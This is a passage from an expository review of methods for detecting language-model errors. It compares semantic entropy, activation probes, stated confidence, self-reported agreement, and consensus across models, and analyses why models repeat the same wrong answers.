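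Farquhar and colleagues aimed to detect only some of the false statements by language models that papers often call hallucinations. They focused on *confabulations*, which they define as wrong claims that are also arbitrary, meaning the model could give a different answer if sampled again. They state that their method, semantic entropy, does not help when a model is consistently wrong because it learned a common misconception, when it reasons in a systematically faulty way, or when its training rewarded misleading answers. Semantic entropy still predicted errors in general better than the other methods, so they concluded that confabulations were a major source of error in the models they tested.

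### Errors that a model repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the remaining errors. For each question, they took the answer that a model gives when it always picks the most probable next word. If that answer was wrong, they sampled fifteen more with fairly little randomness, which makes repetition more likely. They called the error *self-consistent* if all sixteen answers had the same meaning, and inconsistent otherwise.

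They counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion weights, using science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their errors.

Tan and colleagues then tested how well various signals separate each kind of error from correct answers. The table shows the average AUROC for four models with 7 to 14 billion weights on the two sets of questions. A *probe* is a small classifier trained on labeled examples to recognize wrong answers from a model's internal activations.

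| Signal | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probability of the words in the answer | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Probe of the model that answered | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Probes of that model and a second one | 0.94 | 0.86 |

The 0.46 follows largely from the definition. When all the answers to a question have the same meaning, the semantic entropy is zero, and no right answer can have a lower entropy than that. In a bet between a self-consistent error and a right answer, the best possible result for semantic entropy is a tie, so its AUROC can't exceed 0.5. If 92% of right answers also had zero entropy, it would be exactly 0.46. (A few of the individual scores were slightly above 0.5, perhaps because the entropy came from a different set of samples.)

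The other signals don't depend on comparing samples, but they also did worse on self-consistent errors, which is better evidence that these errors are hard to detect. The probe still worked fairly well, so the model's activations often distinguish a repeated error from a right answer even when the answers do not.

### Reading a second model's activations

Tan and colleagues' remedy is to probe a second model as well. The second model reads the question and the first model's answer but doesn't have to write an answer of its own. One probe scores the first model's activations and another scores the second model's. The final score is a weighted average:

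score = (1 − λ) × score from the first model + λ × score from the second model

The weight λ was set to the value that worked best on a separate set of labeled examples. The idea relies on different models repeating different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

Adding the second probe raised the average AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.81 to 0.86. The improvement was larger, from 0.75 to 0.83, when the probes were trained on one set of questions and tested on the other. This test is more realistic, since users rarely have labeled examples of exactly the questions they want to check.

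Part of the benefit may come from using a more knowledgeable model. When Tan and colleagues checked Qwen2.5-7B's answers to science questions, its own activations gave an AUROC of 0.825. Adding activations from the much larger Llama-3.1-70B raised this to 0.879, but Llama's activations alone gave 0.874. With Qwen2.5-72B as the second model, the best weight was λ = 1, which ignores the first model. However, a second model can add useful information without being better than the first. Adding a smaller Llama model with 3 billion parameters raised the AUROC to 0.845, although its own activations gave only 0.813.

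The method needs only one pass through the second model, compared with ten or more samples for semantic entropy. But it needs labeled examples and access to the second model's activations.

### An audit of an on-device model

Comparing samples looks much more useful in an audit of the on-device model, of about 3 billion weights, that Apple lets developers build into their apps. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) tested signals of a wrong answer that a developer could use without access to the model's internals. The table shows each signal's AUROC on trivia questions and math word problems.

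| Signal | Trivia | Math problems |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Hedging in the written reasoning | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Length of the response | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Agreement among five samples, measured as in SelfCheckGPT, was the only signal that worked on both math problems and trivia. Length was moderately informative on the math problems but useless on trivia.

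Pandey and colleagues also built a filter that withholds an answer when the samples disagree too much. In a test on 103 factual questions, the unfiltered model gave 44 right answers and 59 wrong ones. With the filter, it gave 24 right answers and 5 wrong ones and declined the other 74 questions. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 43% to 83%, but the number of right answers fell by almost half.

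The filter also worked on 76 questions with a false premise, such as questions about something that doesn't exist. The model confidently invented an answer to 75% of them, and the filter reduced this to 3%. Withholding answers at random, as often as the filter did on the factual questions, would have reduced it only to about 21%.

### How both findings can be true

Tan and colleagues scored self-consistent errors separately, whereas the audit scored all errors together. Since AUROC is a share of bets won, each kind of error counts in proportion to how common it is. If s is the share of errors that are self-consistent, and both kinds are compared with the same right answers, then

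overall AUROC = s × AUROC on self-consistent errors + (1 − s) × AUROC on other errors

With Tan and colleagues' averages of 0.46 and 0.88, the overall AUROC is 0.84 if 10% of the errors are self-consistent, 0.75 if 31% are and 0.67 if half are. The audit's 0.75 on trivia is therefore compatible with a method that misses nearly all self-consistent errors. (The audit did not measure their share, so the 31% is only an illustration.)

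The formula also shows how a detector can get worse as a model improves. Suppose a small model makes 30 inconsistent and 10 self-consistent errors on 100 questions, while a larger one makes 10 of each. The larger model makes half as many errors, but the detector's overall AUROC falls from 0.78 to 0.67.

Darshan, A and colleagues (2026), in *The Detectability Gap*, report figures for four models of similar size. They drew three answers per question and counted an error as repeated if at least two of the wrong answers matched, a looser standard than Tan and colleagues'. Two of the models, LLaDA and Dream, refine a whole answer in steps instead of writing it word by word. The last column of the table, which covers trivia questions, follows from the formula.

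| Model | Share of errors that are repeated | AUROC on repeated errors | AUROC on other errors | Overall AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | 77% | 0.51 | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77% | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Dream 7B | 30% | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

Disagreement between samples was of little or no use for detecting repeated errors in any of the four models. Its overall score was much higher for Dream mainly because Dream repeated fewer of its errors. Whether an error repeats depends on the model as well as the question. When asked for Charles Dickens's last, unfinished novel, LLaDA answered *Bleak House* all three times instead of *The Mystery of Edwin Drood*, while Dream gave three different wrong answers.

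Darshan and colleagues point out that the gap between the two columns of AUROCs is partly circular, because agreement both defines the repeated errors and serves as the signal. They therefore tried signals that don't reuse the agreement calculation, such as differences in wording across the whole response. The gap shrank but did not disappear. For LLaDA and Dream, they also used how a single answer took shape, without comparing samples. This gave AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.79 on repeated errors, so these errors can still be detected, though less easily.

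The share of repeated errors also depends on the rule for matching answers. When Darshan and colleagues required matching answers to entail each other, LLaDA's share on trivia fell from 77% to 44% and Dream's from 30% to 20%. The share is hard to interpret without knowing the matching rule and the number of samples.

How well semantic entropy predicts correctness also depends on the subject. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports that, with Llama 3.2 3B, it had an AUROC of 0.88 on trivia but 0.69 on medical questions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.58 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Models can learn misconceptions from what people write and then repeat them, much as most people given the same misleading clues would choose Sydney as Australia's capital.

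A low score on TruthfulQA can also come from bad grading. Mittal and Mittal found that a common automatic grader marked about 60% of two small models' answers as correct, although under 30% is typical for models of that size. With those grades, all four detection methods they tried scored close to chance. Grading seems less likely to explain the result in *The Confidence Manifold*, because probes of the model's activations reached 0.77 to 0.92 on the same test.

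A filter can also remove very different shares of errors from different models. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, had models decline trivia questions when their sampled answers disagreed:

| Model | Wrong answers before and after | Right answers before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 22.0% → 11.3% | 77.0% → 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.2% → 6.9% | 67.1% → 54.9% |
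| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.8% → 2.1% | 79.9% → 58.4% |

The filter removed half of Gemma's errors and few of its right answers. It removed most of Llama's errors, but also more than a quarter of its right answers. Repeated errors may explain only part of this difference, since Altinisik and colleagues found that smaller Qwen and Llama models often failed to judge whether their own answers agreed.

### Results for stronger models

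Most of these tests used models with fewer than 15 billion weights. Leading models are much larger and usually reason before they answer, and both differences could increase the share of repeated errors. Tan and colleagues' results for model size suggest this, as does Althoubi's finding that wrong answers coincide more often when reasoning is on.

In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on seven sets of questions and documents. Standard semantic entropy did poorly on all of them, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.62. The share of errors for which all the sampled answers fell into a single group ranged from 39% on ambiguous general questions to 99% on summaries of financial texts.

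These figures probably overstate how often the models repeated the same error. Pawar and colleagues converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and grouped answers whose embeddings were similar enough, rather than testing for entailment. Two readings of a handwritten check that differ by one digit can have very similar embeddings, so the program may group them even though they contradict each other.

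Their other results suggest that the grouping caused part of the failure. A variant of semantic entropy that uses how similar the answers are, instead of sorting them into groups, raised the AUROC from 0.49 to 0.75 on the financial summaries and from 0.50 to 0.77 on the checks. On the other five sets, it improved the AUROC by at most 0.07.

Another measure was how much the average word probability varied across sampled answers, regardless of their meaning. Its AUROC for GPT-5.4 was between 0.56 and 0.81, higher than that of standard semantic entropy on all seven sets. The samples therefore contained information about errors that grouping them by meaning did not capture. But each set had only 30 to 200 examples, too few to establish which method was best.

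## What a model says about its own answer

Drawing ten samples takes about ten times as much computation as drawing one. It takes less computation to ask the model how reliable its answer is. With many commercial models, this is also one of the few options, because their developers do not reveal the probabilities the models compute.

A model can make three kinds of statement about its answer. Suppose it has answered that Condorcet published his jury theorem in 1785. It can give a confidence figure, such as "95%". It can say whether the answer is true when shown it again and asked. It can also report how its attempts compare, for example that two ways of working out the date both gave 1785, or that it wavered between 1785 and 1788. Only the third kind is about agreement, and a model can write that two lines of reasoning agreed without having followed both.

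### How researchers obtain these statements

Researchers usually ask a model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, either with the answer or in a separate request. They can also ask it to choose from a list of labels. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the range, so "Likely" means 60% to 70%. Models also express confidence through hedges such as "probably". *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) collects the numbers and the hedges separately because they may not match.

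For a verdict, the model sees the question with its own answer and has to reply "True" or "False". If its internal probabilities are available, researchers can read how probable each reply was instead of relying on the reply itself. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, adds up the probabilities of different spellings, such as "True" and "TRUE", and calculates

P(True) = probability of all forms of "True" ÷ probability of all forms of "True" or "False"

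If the forms of "True" have a total probability of 0.60, the forms of "False" have 0.15, and other words have the remaining 0.25, then P(True) is 0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.15) = 0.80.

Phalod tested P(True) on five small open models and compared it with the average log probability of the words in the chosen option, which takes no extra request. On difficult school science questions, the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.56 with log probability and 0.89 with P(True). On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, it rose only from 0.59 to 0.67. For TinyLlama, the TruthfulQA score fell from 0.56 to 0.36, which means P(True) was usually higher for its wrong answers than for its right ones. A model that has learned a misconception may well give it as an answer and then rate it as likely to be true.

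### Confidence figures that hardly vary

A score can rank answers only if it differs between them. In *Evidence-Grounded Ensemble Diagnosis of 802.11 Packet Captures*, Henry, Pradhan and Popovic (2026) had language models diagnose Wi-Fi faults from recordings of network traffic. The models sometimes filled gaps in the evidence. When one recording stopped halfway through a device's login, Claude Sonnet 4.5 concluded that the network had rejected the password.

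The stated confidence was exactly 0.95 in 74 of the study's 104 cases. If that figure was equally common for right and wrong diagnoses, about half of all pairs of one right and one wrong diagnosis were tied (0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.50). The AUROC then could not have exceeded 0.75, even if the right diagnosis had the higher confidence in all the remaining pairs. Henry, Pradhan and Choukir (2026) later analyzed the same cases in *Diagnosis as Percolation on an Evidence Graph* and found an AUROC of only 0.49.

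The researchers also built a score from the stability of the diagnosis across runs and the validity of the evidence it cited. This score did slightly better in the later analysis, with an AUROC of 0.60. In the first study it reached only 0.55 for the majority diagnosis of nine candidates, partly because the candidates often agreed on a wrong diagnosis. In three cases, none of the nine found a problem in a recording of a confirmed failure.

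Small models' stated confidence also varies little on ordinary questions. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion weights state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage.

### Standing by an answer

Even when a model's stated confidence varies, it may depend on something other than whether the answer is correct. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested this with a two-stage design borrowed from animal experiments. In those experiments, a rat chooses left or right based on a smell, then either waits for a possible reward or gives up and starts again.

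In the first stage, the model answers a question. It then sees the question and its answer in a separate request and rates its confidence. Neither request mentions what comes next. In the second stage, it sees the question and answer again, without the rating, and decides whether to give the answer to a user or withhold it. (The user is fictitious.)

The same rating can then predict both whether the answer is right and whether the model will keep it. Kumaran calculated an AUROC for each prediction, first using the ten-label scale and then using the probability that the model had assigned to its chosen option, corrected by temperature scaling. The table covers four models that answered without reasoning first. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, here with four options each.

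| Model and questions | Stated confidence: right or wrong | Stated confidence: kept or withheld | Token probability: right or wrong | Token probability: kept or withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, SimpleQA | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4, SimpleQA | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Qwen 3, SimpleQA | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 3, MMLU-Pro | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
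| Gemma 4, MMLU-Pro | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Qwen 3, MMLU-Pro | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

Stated confidence predicted the model's decision better than it predicted correctness in all eight rows, with a median gap of 0.13. The median gap for token probabilities was only 0.02, although Gemma 3 and GPT-4o had clear gaps on SimpleQA. Token probabilities were better than stated confidence at identifying right answers in every row. Asking models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 gave similar results, except that Gemma 4 gave a rating of 100 on more than 98% of the MMLU-Pro questions, which made its ratings useless.

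The models' decisions to withhold answers were only weakly related to whether the answers were right. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o withheld 85% of its wrong answers but also 65% of its right ones. The answers it kept were right about 80% of the time, compared with 64% for all its answers. Gemma 4 withheld 17% of its wrong answers and 14% of its right ones, which raised its accuracy by less than one percentage point. A rating can therefore predict Gemma 4's decisions well and still be almost useless for finding its mistakes.

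Kumaran repeated the test with four models that reasoned before answering: Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 with reasoning switched on. Across four sets of questions, the gap for stated confidence was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, with a median of 0.16. But token probabilities had lost their advantage, and stated confidence predicted correctness better in four of the seven combinations where token probabilities were available. As in Bahuguna's experiment, a model has often settled on its answer by the time it finishes reasoning. For these models, stated confidence may be the best signal a user can get from a single pass, even though it tracks the model's decisions more closely than it tracks whether they are correct.

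### What else the confidence figure contains

The gap could arise even if stated confidence is only an estimate of correctness. If a model withholds every answer it rates below 70% and gives the rest, its rating predicts that decision perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, however well or badly the rating predicts correctness.

Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. If answers with a token probability of 0.7 typically get a rating of 0.80, an answer with that probability and a rating of 0.90 has a remainder of +0.10. Across the eight combinations from the table, this remainder predicted the decision with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, about chance. When Kumaran instead removed the part of the token probabilities that stated confidence could account for, the remainder still predicted both correctness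 (0.69) and the decision (0.63).

Kumaran concludes that stated confidence partly reflects a readiness to commit to the answer, separate from any evidence that the answer is right. Random error that affected both the rating and the later decision could also explain this, since it would remain after the subtraction and would predict the decision but not correctness. Either way, for models that answer without reasoning, whatever stated confidence adds to token probabilities seems to help little in finding errors.

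Gemma 4's activations contained a similar pattern. A probe that read them just after the answer, before the model had seen the request to decide, could predict the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94 and the answer's correctness with an AUROC of 0.66. At the end of the question, before the model had answered, the AUROCs were only 0.68 and 0.53, so most of the information about the decision appeared after the model answered.

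A further experiment tested whether this internal state affects the decision or merely accompanies it. It used *steering*, which means adding a chosen pattern to a model's activations while it runs:

1. Kumaran averaged the activations for the 100 answers with the highest stated confidence and subtracted the average for the 100 with the lowest. The difference is a direction from low to high confidence.
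2. A similar calculation gave a direction for token probabilities. Removing what the two had in common left a direction specific to stated confidence.
3. On 200 other questions, Kumaran pushed the activations one way or the other along this direction at the moment when Gemma 4 had to decide.

Pushing Gemma 4 toward low confidence made it withhold more answers. Pushing it toward high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because it withheld only 15% of its answers to begin with. The state behind the model's stated confidence therefore seems to influence whether it withholds an answer. Pushing along the direction specific to token probabilities also changed these decisions, so stated confidence is not the only influence. The causal evidence comes from only one model, because the two directions in Gemma 3 were too similar to separate.

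### A test in which stated confidence did well

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) found that stated confidence was much more informative. DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 99 trivia questions in their own words. The table shows AUROCs for identifying correct answers.

| Signal | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
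|---|---|---|
| Confidence figure given with the answer | 0.956 | 0.937 |
| Later estimate that the answer is true | 0.920 | 0.959 |
| Agreement with three further samples | 0.765 | 0.790 |

Agreement did worse mainly because the models repeated their errors. For four of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers, all three further samples gave the same answer. Such an error can at best tie in a bet against a right answer, so agreement could not have scored more than (5 × 1 + 4 × 0.5) ÷ 9 = 0.78 for DeepSeek. Sonnet repeated two of its eight errors in this way, so its limit was 0.875.

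With so few errors, a single one can change an AUROC by a tenth, so the ranking of the signals is tentative, as it was in Ding's comparison, where self-agreement came out slightly ahead. The tasks also differed from Kumaran's. These models were right more than 90% of the time. It may be easier for a model to detect that it has no good answer to an obscure question than to detect that the answer it picked from four plausible options could be wrong. The two studies used different models too, so they do not show which difference mattered.

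Grading also affected the result. The automatic grader marked seven right answers as wrong, for example because the model wrote "Hazell" and the answer key had "James Hazell". A confident right answer marked wrong looks like an overconfident error. Meyer and colleagues corrected these seven grades by hand, but they checked only the answers marked wrong, so they would have missed any wrong answers marked right.

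### Can a model report its own agreement?

If a model gave 1785 in seven samples, 1788 in two and 1794 in one, an accurate report would be that the answer is probably 1785, possibly 1788 and just conceivably 1794. Few researchers have tested directly whether models can produce such reports. The clearest test is *SelfReflect* (2025), which measures how far a model's summary of its possible answers differs from the answers it gives when sampled. None of the models tested could describe their own uncertainty accurately, even with step-by-step reasoning or extra training for the task. They could when the researchers first sampled several answers and showed them to the model. Models can therefore summarize disagreement among answers they are shown, but this still requires generating the samples.

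Other studies test the match indirectly, by comparing how firmly a model words a claim with how often its samples support it. *MetaFaith* (2025) scores a response as

faithfulness = 1 − average |decisiveness − agreement|

The average is over the claims in the response. Decisiveness is how sure a claim sounds to a reader, from 0 to 1, and agreement is the share of further samples that do not contradict it. If a model flatly states the year 1785 and 70% of its samples do not contradict that, the score is 0.7. If it instead writes "probably 1785" and readers take this to mean 70%, the score is 1.

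*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that leading models typically get 0.5 to 0.7 on a version of this score that gives every level of agreement equal weight. These scores are poor, because a model whose agreement was spread evenly from 0 to 1 would get about 0.5 by always sounding certain and 0.75 by always sounding half sure. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found similar weaknesses in seven reasoning models and no improvement from reasoning training by itself. The results also depended on how the researchers measured a model's underlying confidence, so a model may not have a single inner confidence level to report.

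Developers could train models to report their uncertainty more accurately. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) trains a model on responses whose hedging matches how much its sampled answers agree. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* tried to teach Gemma 3 4B to state its self-agreement as a number. The planned experiment failed, but the approach worked once the method was changed afterwards. If such training fully succeeded, users could learn a model's self-agreement from a single answer. Self-agreement would still be an unreliable sign of correctness, because a model that always wrongly answers 1788 would accurately report that all its attempts agree.

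### Judging its own examples

A model can also be consistent or inconsistent across tasks. In many automated systems, the same model writes something, such as code, and then reviews it. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested whether models use a concept the same way in both roles. The model first produces something that should meet a condition, such as being a valid example of a concept, and in a second request judges whether it does. The score is the rate at which the model approves its own result, adjusted so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

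Ten leading models took twelve such tests on 491 concepts. In one test, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then answers it. In another, it lists the attributes of an example. Gemini 2.5 chose the six-yard line on a soccer field, listed attributes such as being clearly marked, and later answered that the line did not have all of them. The models usually accepted their own single examples (0.89 on average) but were less consistent about lists of examples (0.60).

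An inconsistent reviewer is hard to use, because its objections may have nothing to do with the quality of the work. Mancoridis and Hitzig tested whether more consistent models are also safer, using a collection of physician-confirmed medical mistakes by language models. The more consistent models reproduced more of the mistakes, even after an adjustment for their scores on medical exam questions. A rise of 0.1 in consistency went with about 12% higher odds of reproducing a mistake. The "consistency dilemma" in the paper's title is that consistency makes a model easier to build into an automated system but also went with more of these mistakes.

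The evidence for the dilemma is limited. The pattern comes from comparing only ten models. Within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes about it. Most of the twelve tests could be left out without changing the result much, but the link weakened considerably without one in which the model gives an answer with an incomplete explanation and then judges it. Many of the medical mistakes were also omissions, such as advice that left out a safety warning, so this test may simply have identified models that accept incomplete answers.

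The scores may also partly measure a tendency to approve any answer. A model that says "yes" whenever it is asked whether its work meets a condition will look highly consistent on many of the tests, but it will also approve its own mistakes. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated this tendency from a stable grasp of the concept.

The earlier paper *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis and others, 2025) documents models that correctly answer the key test questions about a concept without understanding it. For instance, a model might define a rhyme scheme correctly and then write a poem that breaks it. The inconsistency reveals a weakness that the right answer had hidden. The medical results suggest almost the opposite danger, that a model can pass this kind of consistency check and still be unreliable.

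### What a contradiction proves

A model that accepts both a claim and its negation, or rejects both, is wrong about exactly one of them. If its two answers are consistent, they could both be right or both be wrong. Suppose a model judges 100 claims and, separately, their negations, and contradicts itself on 12 of the pairs. Those 12 pairs contain 12 wrong answers, and the other 88 could contain anywhere from 0 to 176. The error rate over all 200 answers is therefore somewhere between 6% and 94%. If the model had never contradicted itself, its error rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

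The lower limit is still useful where no answer key exists. In 2024, Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed such checks for models that may be better at a task than the people evaluating them. They looked for violations of simple logical rules in chess evaluations, forecasts and legal judgments. For example, a strong chess engine sometimes gave very different values to two positions that were equivalent under the rules, so at least one value had to be wrong, even if no human player could say which.

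The same reasoning applies to confidence figures, because the probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to 100%. If a model gives 70% to "Condorcet published before 1787" and 50% to the opposite, its two figures are off by a total of at least 20 points, whatever the correct probability is. Meyer and colleagues ran a version of this check. They asked each model how likely its answer was to be wrong, subtracted that figure from 100%, and compared the result with the model's earlier estimate that the answer was true. The two figures differed by an average of 4 points for DeepSeek and 7 for Sonnet. These gaps are small, but they moved 4% of DeepSeek's answers and 6% of Sonnet's across an 80% threshold, so a filter using that threshold would have treated those answers differently because of the wording alone.

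A contradiction proves an error only if the two claims cannot both be true and each is definitely true or false. A model that calls a parachute a vehicle in one reply and denies it in the next may be changing its answer to a question that has no definite answer, as 30% of the Princeton students did. Two models can also accept the same contradictory pair, which reveals errors they share.

### Reversals after "Are you sure?"

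A user can also look for a contradiction by challenging the answer. If a model answers 1785 but changes to 1788 when asked "Are you sure?", at least one answer was wrong. But the question may have caused the change, because a model can respond to it as a sign that the user disagrees. *Certainty robustness* (2026) examines how stable models' answers are under such challenges.

The fact that a model keeps an answer when challenged is some evidence that the answer is right, but only if the model changes a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones. Suppose it gets 80 of 100 questions right, and a challenge makes it change 8 of the right answers and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. The answers it keeps are then right 88% of the time (72 of 82), although 8 of the 18 it changed had also been right. If it instead changes a quarter of each kind, the answers it keeps are right 80% of the time,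 the same as before the challenge.

A warning in the prompt can also make a model withhold more answers. In Kumaran's second stage, the standard instructions included a warning that some questions had no correct option and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". GPT-4o withheld 72% of its SimpleQA answers with this warning and 35% of the same answers without it.

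## Different developers' models giving the same answer

One model's samples can agree because of a habit, such as a preference for a particular wrong option. A model from another developer has different weights and partly different training data, so it may not share the habit. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, compared the two kinds of agreement as ways of choosing an answer:

1. Qwen3-235B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, wrote twelve solutions to each problem.
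2. To use self-agreement, Liu took the most common answer among the twelve.
3. To use consensus, Liu had four models (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) solve the problem once each, without seeing the twelve solutions. The solution whose answer matched the most models won.

The table's last column shows the share of problems for which at least one of the twelve solutions was right, which is the highest score any method of choosing among them could reach. OlympiadBench is a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems.

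| Questions | Self-agreement | Consensus of four models | Best possible choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30 problems) | 36.7% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2025 (30) | 33.3% | 40.0% | 43.3% |
| OlympiadBench (674) | 65.4% | 72.6% | 79.1% |
| MATH-500 (500) | 95.2% | 96.6% | 98.6% |
| GPQA (198) | 33.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (1,000) | 43.8% | 46.2% | 48.9% |

On AIME 2024, consensus picked the right answer whenever at least one model had given it. The 20-point gain is only six problems, but it is unlikely to be due to chance. The gain on GPQA is five questions and could easily be due to chance.

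Consensus might also have won because the other three models were better than Qwen at these problems. To test this, Liu compared mixed groups of models with groups of repeated samples from each of the same models, keeping the members' average accuracy equal. Mixing models still gained 12.5 to 16.7 points on AIME 2024, but on AIME 2025 and GPQA the results ranged from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 3.6. The evidence that different models help because they are different therefore comes largely from the 30 problems in AIME 2024.

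*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) also found gains, though smaller ones. Among six models of similar accuracy, three answers from different models beat three answers from the best model by 2.7 points on average. On MATH-500 the gain was 2.0 points, which could be due to chance.

Self-agreement was better than agreement between models at distinguishing correct chosen answers from wrong ones. On AIME 2024, its AUROC was 0.10 to 0.13 higher. (Liu calls this better calibration, but AUROC measures discrimination.) A user might therefore prefer several models for getting the best answer to each problem, but repeated samples from one model for deciding which problems to check by hand.

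### A formula for unanimous errors

When every model gives the same wrong answer, no measure of agreement can reveal the mistake. Liu derives a formula for how often this happens from three quantities:

- *a*, the models' average accuracy
- ρ, the average error correlation between two models
- *s*, the chance that a model, when it is wrong, gives the one wrong answer that is popular with the others

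The formula assumes that questions differ in difficulty and that the models answer independently once the difficulty is fixed. The spread of difficulties follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with its width set to produce the error correlation ρ. If M is the number of models and k = 1/ρ − 1, then

P(all give the same wrong answer) = sᴹ × Π ((1 − a)k + j) ÷ (k + j)

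where the product runs over j = 0, 1, …, M − 1. The product is the chance that all the models are wrong, and sᴹ is the chance that they all give the popular wrong answer.

For three models with an accuracy of 0.6 and independent errors, the chance that all are wrong is 0.4³, or 6.4%. If s, the chance that a wrong model chooses the popular wrong answer, is 0.5, then the chance that three wrong models all choose it is 0.5³, or 12.5%. The chance that all three models give the popular wrong answer is the product of the two, or 0.8%.

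With an error correlation of 0.5, k is 1. The first model is still wrong 40% of the time, but an error suggests that the question is hard, so the second model is then wrong with probability (0.4 + 1) ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.7. If both are wrong, the third is wrong with probability (0.4 + 2) ÷ (1 + 2) = 0.8. All three are wrong 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 22.4% of the time, and they give the same wrong answer 2.8% of the time.

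We can use the same assumptions to calculate the chance that all three models are right, and therefore how much to trust a unanimous answer. The table assumes that models never agree on a less popular wrong answer.

| Error correlation | All three wrong | Same wrong answer (s = 0.5) | All three right | Unanimous answer right (s = 0.5) | Unanimous answer right (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 0.8% | 21.6% | 96% | 77% |
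| 0.25 | 14.1% | 1.8% | 31.9% | 95% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 22.4% | 2.8% | 41.6% | 94% | 65% |

Correlation more than triples the number of unanimous errors, but it also makes the models right together more often, so it makes a unanimous answer only slightly less reliable when s is 0.5. The popularity of the wrong answer matters much more. When s is 1, as on a yes/no question, a unanimous answer from models with correlated errors is barely more reliable than a single model's answer.

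Liu extended the formula to allow for several popular wrong answers, because the version with only one predicted a rate of unanimous errors of 41% on MMLU-Pro, where the actual rate was 14%. On seven sets of questions, the extended formula's predictions of this rate were off by 0.9 percentage points on average. A user needs correct answers to a sample of questions to measure a, ρ and s. The user can then apply the formula to estimate how far to trust agreement on similar questions.

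### Wrong answers that coincide

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) directly measured s, the rate at which two models' wrong answers match. It used the published answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford University. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

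In the earlier example, two models are each right on 80% of questions, with both right on 72% and both wrong on 12%. If their answers match on 60% of the questions they both get wrong, they agree on a wrong answer for 7.2% of all questions, and an answer they agree on is right 91% of the time. If their answers matched on only a third of the questions they both get wrong, an answer they agree on would be right 95% of the time.

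More accurate models shared more of their wrong answers. In Kim and colleagues' statistical analysis of HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation above average in accuracy would give the same answer on about 74% of the questions both got wrong. Coming from the same developer added only about two percentage points. Models sold under different brand names may also be the same underlying model. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, matched on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public information linking the two.

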